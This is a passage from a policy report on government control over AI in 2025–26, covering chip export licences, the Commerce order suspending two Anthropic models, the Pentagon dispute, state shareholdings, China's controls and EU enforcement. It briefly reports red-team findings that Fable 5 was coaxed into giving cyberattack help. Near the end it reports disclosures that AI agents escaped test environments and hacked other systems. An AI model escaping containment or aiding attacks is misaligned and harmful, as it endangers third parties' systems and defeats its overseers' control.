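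Trump was in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced the withdrawal. That day Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells. Two days later Trump and the UAE's president presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Under an outline agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

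Stargate UAE is the first large project on the campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

Licences came more slowly than announcements, and the first ones under Trump went to American companies. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. Later in November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

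The table converts these figures to H100-equivalents, counting an A100 as a little under a third of an H100 and a Blackwell as 2.3 to 2.5 H100s.

| Allowance, approval or delivery | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: basic cap for one country, 2025–27 | About 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: an authorised local company, by end of 2027 | About 320,000 |
| Microsoft in the UAE: delivered by November 2025 | About 6,800 |
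| Microsoft in the UAE: approved September 2025 | About 19,000 |
| G42: approved November 2025 | 80,000–88,000 |
| Humain: approved November 2025 | 80,000–88,000 |
| G42's share of the outline agreement, if all Blackwells | 230,000–250,000 a year |

The approvals for G42 and Humain limit how many chips they could buy, and do not show how many arrived. If Humain buys its full allowance, the Saudi state will own almost twice the AI computing power of the US government's El Capitan supercomputer, or about a twentieth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Emirati customers, by contrast, can use Microsoft's chips in the UAE but do not own them.

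G42's allowance would fill less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, so the site needs further licences or chips that an American company owns. If Oracle owns the chips, the site will mainly add to American firms' capability, although the UAE will have legal control over the site.

G42 could have bought its 2025 allowance under the Diffusion Rule if BIS had authorised it as a local company, so the rule's withdrawal does not explain all of this. Under the outline agreement, however, G42's share would pass the rule's limit of 320,000 in the second year. The withdrawal has therefore made room for much larger purchases than officials are known to have approved for G42 and Humain.

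### Who gained from the withdrawal

Chip makers asked for the withdrawal, but probably gained less from it than they had hoped. Chips were scarce in 2025 and 2026, so Nvidia could sell nearly everything it made. A cap on sales to India would have affected who got the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. The company did gain a wider choice of customers, which will be worth more once supply catches up.

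The withdrawal freed American cloud companies from limits on where they could build, though the largest had plenty of room under them. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have put 350,000 in a single middle-group country. But the companies also lost an advantage, because the rule would have held back their foreign competitors. The November 2026 rule restores part of that advantage. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that Amazon can install in Malaysia without one. Gayed calls this exemption a "five-country carve-out".

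The benefit to foreign governments depended on what they could offer. The Gulf monarchies could offer money, cheap energy and investments, and they obtained approvals for companies they own or largely control. Most other countries in the middle group went back to buying chips without a licence, which helped their companies and the few governments that could afford a large data centre.

### A general rule replaced by bargaining

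Whether the US government gave up control depends on the starting point. The powers officials had at the end of 2024 are a fairer baseline than those the Diffusion Rule would have created, because the rule was never enforced.

| Subject | End of 2024 | Diffusion Rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the Gulf | Licence | Caps and authorisations | Licence, after negotiation |
| Chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | No licence | Caps and authorisations | Licence, except for American companies |
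| Chips for India and most of the middle group | No licence | Caps and authorisations | No licence |
| H200s for China | Refused by default | Refused by default | Case by case, with 25% to the government |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | No licence | Indirect limits, through conditions on data centres | Licence above about 760 H100s |
| Weights of the largest closed models | No specific rule | Licence | No specific rule |

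The government had more formal legal control over chips in December 2026 than two years earlier. It had given up a much larger set of powers before using them, then taken back the parts aimed at China. The H200 decision is the only clear loosening since 2024, and officials kept the power to refuse any individual sale.

The US government has changed how it uses its power over chip exports more than how much power it has. When licences are negotiated rather than set by a general rule, a company can't look up its allowance and has to find out what officials want, which may be a share of revenue, investment in American data centres or better security. Each licence therefore gives the government more leverage. Negotiation also favours companies and monarchies with access to the president, and an official who needs an investment announcement soon may accept weak conditions on the chips.

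Nvidia's behaviour suggests that the leverage is real. According to Faisal, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits. No law yet required this, but Congress was about to consider a bill that might.

### The defence bill

Congress wants to limit the bargaining. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, got an earlier chip measure removed from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Republican Senator Jim Banks got a new one into the Senate's version of the bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The Megaspeed scandal then brought more support. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the Speaker of the House on a growing consensus for limits.

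On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that his was the last approval needed to attach three bills:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
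- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

On 4 December the final text was still unpublished, and neither house had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text and Trump signs it. Trump could then no longer offer China Blackwell chips in return for a share of the revenue, as he did with the H200, and Congress could block other sales he had already agreed to.

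## Evidence on the other side: state orders, shareholdings and China

The export laws that let the US government withhold chips also let it restrict access to finished models. On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that night, no customer anywhere could use them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic kept its model weights, staff and access to chips throughout.

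### How Washington stopped two models

Anthropic had released both models that Tuesday. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and was for vetted organisations that look for software flaws. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic told Axios the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

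On Thursday evening Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give information that could help in cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by raising the alarm. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

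Officials spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat that they did not explain. The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The two sides give different accounts of that day. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order when he refused. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the order a misunderstanding and wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. But neither side disputes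 that Anthropic left the models running while officials were asking and switched them off once ordered to.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the Amazon report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 had produced one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including some of its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

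Other testers had found more. Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote on release day that his team had got malicious answers out of Fable 5 within hours, and that after two more days the model would sometimes carry out several steps of a malicious task. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives those concerns as another possible motive, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. The government may have had better reasons than the Amazon report, but it has not published them.

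### A licence requirement for using a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He threatened criminal charges if Anthropic disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and the law did not require them to.

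The legal basis was doubtful. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 and gets an answer, the weights stay where they are, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has exported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS did not already have it.

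Lutnick also relied on a provision about the military intelligence services of a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the export rules have an exception for widely available software, which might have covered Fable 5. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

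The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut out everyone. That included the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Foreign governments learned that their access to an American model depends on the US government as well as on the vendor. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

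### What the government got for lifting the order

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company's own account is more specific:

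- It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will set aside a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research.

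The government therefore gained information and access, but not possession. It is hard to tell how much of this was new, because Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The company had been letting officials test models before release for nearly two years, and it did not say how much compute it would provide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the market had returned to where it stood before the order. He also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a long fight.

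OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence of the change. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as a response to government pressure. OpenAI had received no order to do this, and the testing scheme that Trump had set up that month was voluntary. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first.

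Legal control had moved toward the state, and the speed of the shutdown counts against the view that governments cannot use their powers over AI companies. But the power had limits. The order came three days after the release, and only because another company had raised the alarm. It would not have stopped Anthropic's American employees from using the models to build the next ones. Officials could send another letter at any time, but they could lose that authority if a judge ruled that using a model is not an export, unless Congress gave them a firmer legal basis.

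### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials had less success getting Anthropic to supply what they wanted. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In later negotiations it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

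The argument grew worse after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, whose software the military used to run Claude, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, saw it as a sign that Claude might refuse to work in the next operation. He told the *All-In* podcast that he had gone to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and that the Pentagon's leaders then realised they had no alternative supplier (Fortune, 2026).

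In February officials threatened to cut Anthropic off, although one conceded they would need an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). They also threatened to make the company drop its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty. It is uncertain whether the act would let officials make a company change a product, and not just deliver an existing one sooner. Amodei replied publicly that the government was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. Officials instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told the whole government to stop working with it.

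Replacing Claude took about seven months. In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Palantir had built parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software, around Claude (Reuters, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). By September about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. He told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, with or without a dispute (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

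The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one supply chain risk designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but bars it from punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms.

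Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges took key definitions from a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

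Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work.

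Anthropic and the Pentagon needed each other less than it first appeared. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost a customer, but three months later investors valued it at $965 billion. The Pentagon never got Claude on its own terms, but it found other suppliers. It depended on the leading labs as a group, and they compete with one another. If one lab had been a year ahead of the others, seven months of switching would have left the military with a much worse model.

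The break was also less complete than the designation implied. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos in June while the department was calling the model's maker a risk. The government's access shifted from one company's models to others', but the companies kept possession of them. Officials gained some legal control over which models contractors may use, but whether they keep it depends on the rehearing.

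### Public shareholdings

A government can own part of a company and still have little formal control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. According to Intel's announcement, all of this money came from grants the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The government got no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

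The size of a stake tells us little about the power that comes with it, as the following examples show.

| Holding | Size | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel, 2025 | About 10% | No director; votes with the board on most matters |
| US government in U.S. Steel, 2025 | One "golden share" | Can veto moves such as shifting production abroad |
| Chinese state investors in a ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 | 1% | Appoint one of three directors |
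| US government in OpenAI, proposed | 5% | Would depend on the terms |

Taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise, but the government's stake does not let officials decide which chips Intel makes or who gets them first. Intel is also not a frontier AI developer, and its chips play a small part in training frontier models. The stake will outlast the administration unless the government sells it, but it has given the government hardly any control over AI.

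A 5% government stake in OpenAI would at least be in a company that builds frontier models, but it would not give the government control. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, yet the OpenAI Foundation, which held slightly less, got the right to appoint the board. At the $500 billion valuation investors used that month, a 5% stake would have been worth $25 billion.

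The effect on capability also depends on how the government would get the shares. If it bought new ones, OpenAI could spend the $25 billion on compute and become more capable. If OpenAI gave them away, taxpayers would get a share of future profits, but the company would have no new money for compute. In either case, officials would have a financial interest in OpenAI's success while deciding how strictly to regulate it and its rivals. A golden share would suit a government that cares about control, because it could provide a veto over particular decisions, such as selling the weights abroad, without costing much.

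### Should the government take over a lab?

Supporters of nationalisation want control over what a lab builds, which neither a passive stake nor an export order provides. Aschenbrenner expected a government project partly because of the need for protection from spies and the danger of leaving an extremely powerful technology to a chief executive. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a milder proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They wanted the government to build and run its own AI so that national security would not depend on a few companies.

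The events of 2026 strengthened both arguments. The Pentagon discovered during military operations that it relied on a supplier that disagreed with it about how to use the product. Officials also learned of Fable 5's weakness from Amazon, and a government with its own frontier researchers might have found it first.

Nationalising a frontier AI lab would be expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is close to the $1 trillion that Trump requested for defence in fiscal 2026. The government would get only one lab for that money, and most of the lab's compute is rented. A president could not simply seize the company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Researchers who disliked their new employer could also leave.

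A government takeover could also concentrate too much power, even if it were competent and affordable. This was the main reason Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, tentatively concluded in 2024 that the West should not have just one AGI project. Rival labs can at least check one another, and a government outside them can check them all. If the government ran the only project, its own courts and legislature would have to check it.

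With the June directive, officials stopped two models in an afternoon by sending a letter. A government that mostly wants to stop companies from doing things therefore has little reason to buy a lab. It has a stronger reason if it wants particular models built on terms the companies reject.

### China

China's leading models come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies employ the researchers and hold the model weights, so in terms of possession, AI capability in China is with firms. But Chinese officials can direct these companies in ways that American officials cannot, or at least do not, direct American ones.

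Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment, before offering them to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

Officials also influence what companies buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Companies short of compute gave up chips they were ready to buy because officials wanted them to use Chinese ones.

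In DeepSeek's case, the quality of Huawei's chips limited what such direction could achieve. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips after the company's success in early 2025. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late.

The Chinese state owns part of the country's AI industry. China Telecom, a state company, trained a model with about a trillion parameters on Chinese chips in 2024, and government funds have invested large sums in AI firms. A 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary gives state investors a third of its board seats. But state-owned developers have not produced China's best models.

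In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to extend its control to exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft rules for 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is the kind of use that Lutnick treated as an export. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing.

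China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The government therefore learns about these exports now and may later gain the power to refuse them. If it ever blocked new open models, states without a frontier lab could lose their main way to possess weights close to the frontier.

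Suppose we count every Chinese company as part of the state. The table uses Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025 and, for public machines, the rough 4% we derived earlier from Pilz and colleagues' data.

| What counts as the state | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Public machines only | About 4% |
| Public machines and all Chinese companies | About 9% |
| Everyone except the five hyperscalers and xAI | About 26% |

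The second figure is more than twice the first, but companies outside China would still hold about nine-tenths of the compute. The third is an upper limit that the true figure cannot reach, because it includes thousands of ordinary businesses. The classification cannot reverse the trend since 2024 either, because the share held by everyone outside the five hyperscalers, including all governments and Chinese companies, fell from 37% to 29%.

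Treating Chinese companies as part of the state makes a bigger difference to the count of models. Government projects made at most two of the 95 notable models of 2025. Adding Alibaba's 11 would raise the state's share from about 2% to 14%, before counting any other Chinese developer. Chinese companies own about 5% of the compute but remain only some months behind the best American models, partly because they rent more compute abroad. A count of the chips they own therefore understates what the Chinese state could direct.

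The companies possess the AI capability, but the state has unusually strong legal control. Counting them as fully state-owned would overstate that control, because they choose most of their own research and compete fiercely. Most of the control was in place before 2025, so China adds more to the state's overall share than to any shift since then. The draft export rules would give the state new control.

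### The European Commission's new powers

No EU company runs a frontier lab, but the EU has the strongest legal powers over the companies that do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The leading American labs therefore face much larger maximum fines in the EU than the $1 million allowed under California's frontier AI law.

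By early December the Commission had made little use of these powers. It had not announced a fine or kept a model off the market. It had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked into other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

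The outcome of the investigations could depend on an exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover a model that a company is still testing, even if the model breaks into someone else's computer. If they are right, the Commission has much weaker powers over internal models than over products.

Legal control has nevertheless moved toward a public authority here, and the shift should last longer than an American executive order because only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change the law behind it, although they did amend other parts of that law in July 2026. The Commission's reach depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. It could order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU, but it had no power to restore access to Fable 5 when Lutnick's order cut off European users in June.
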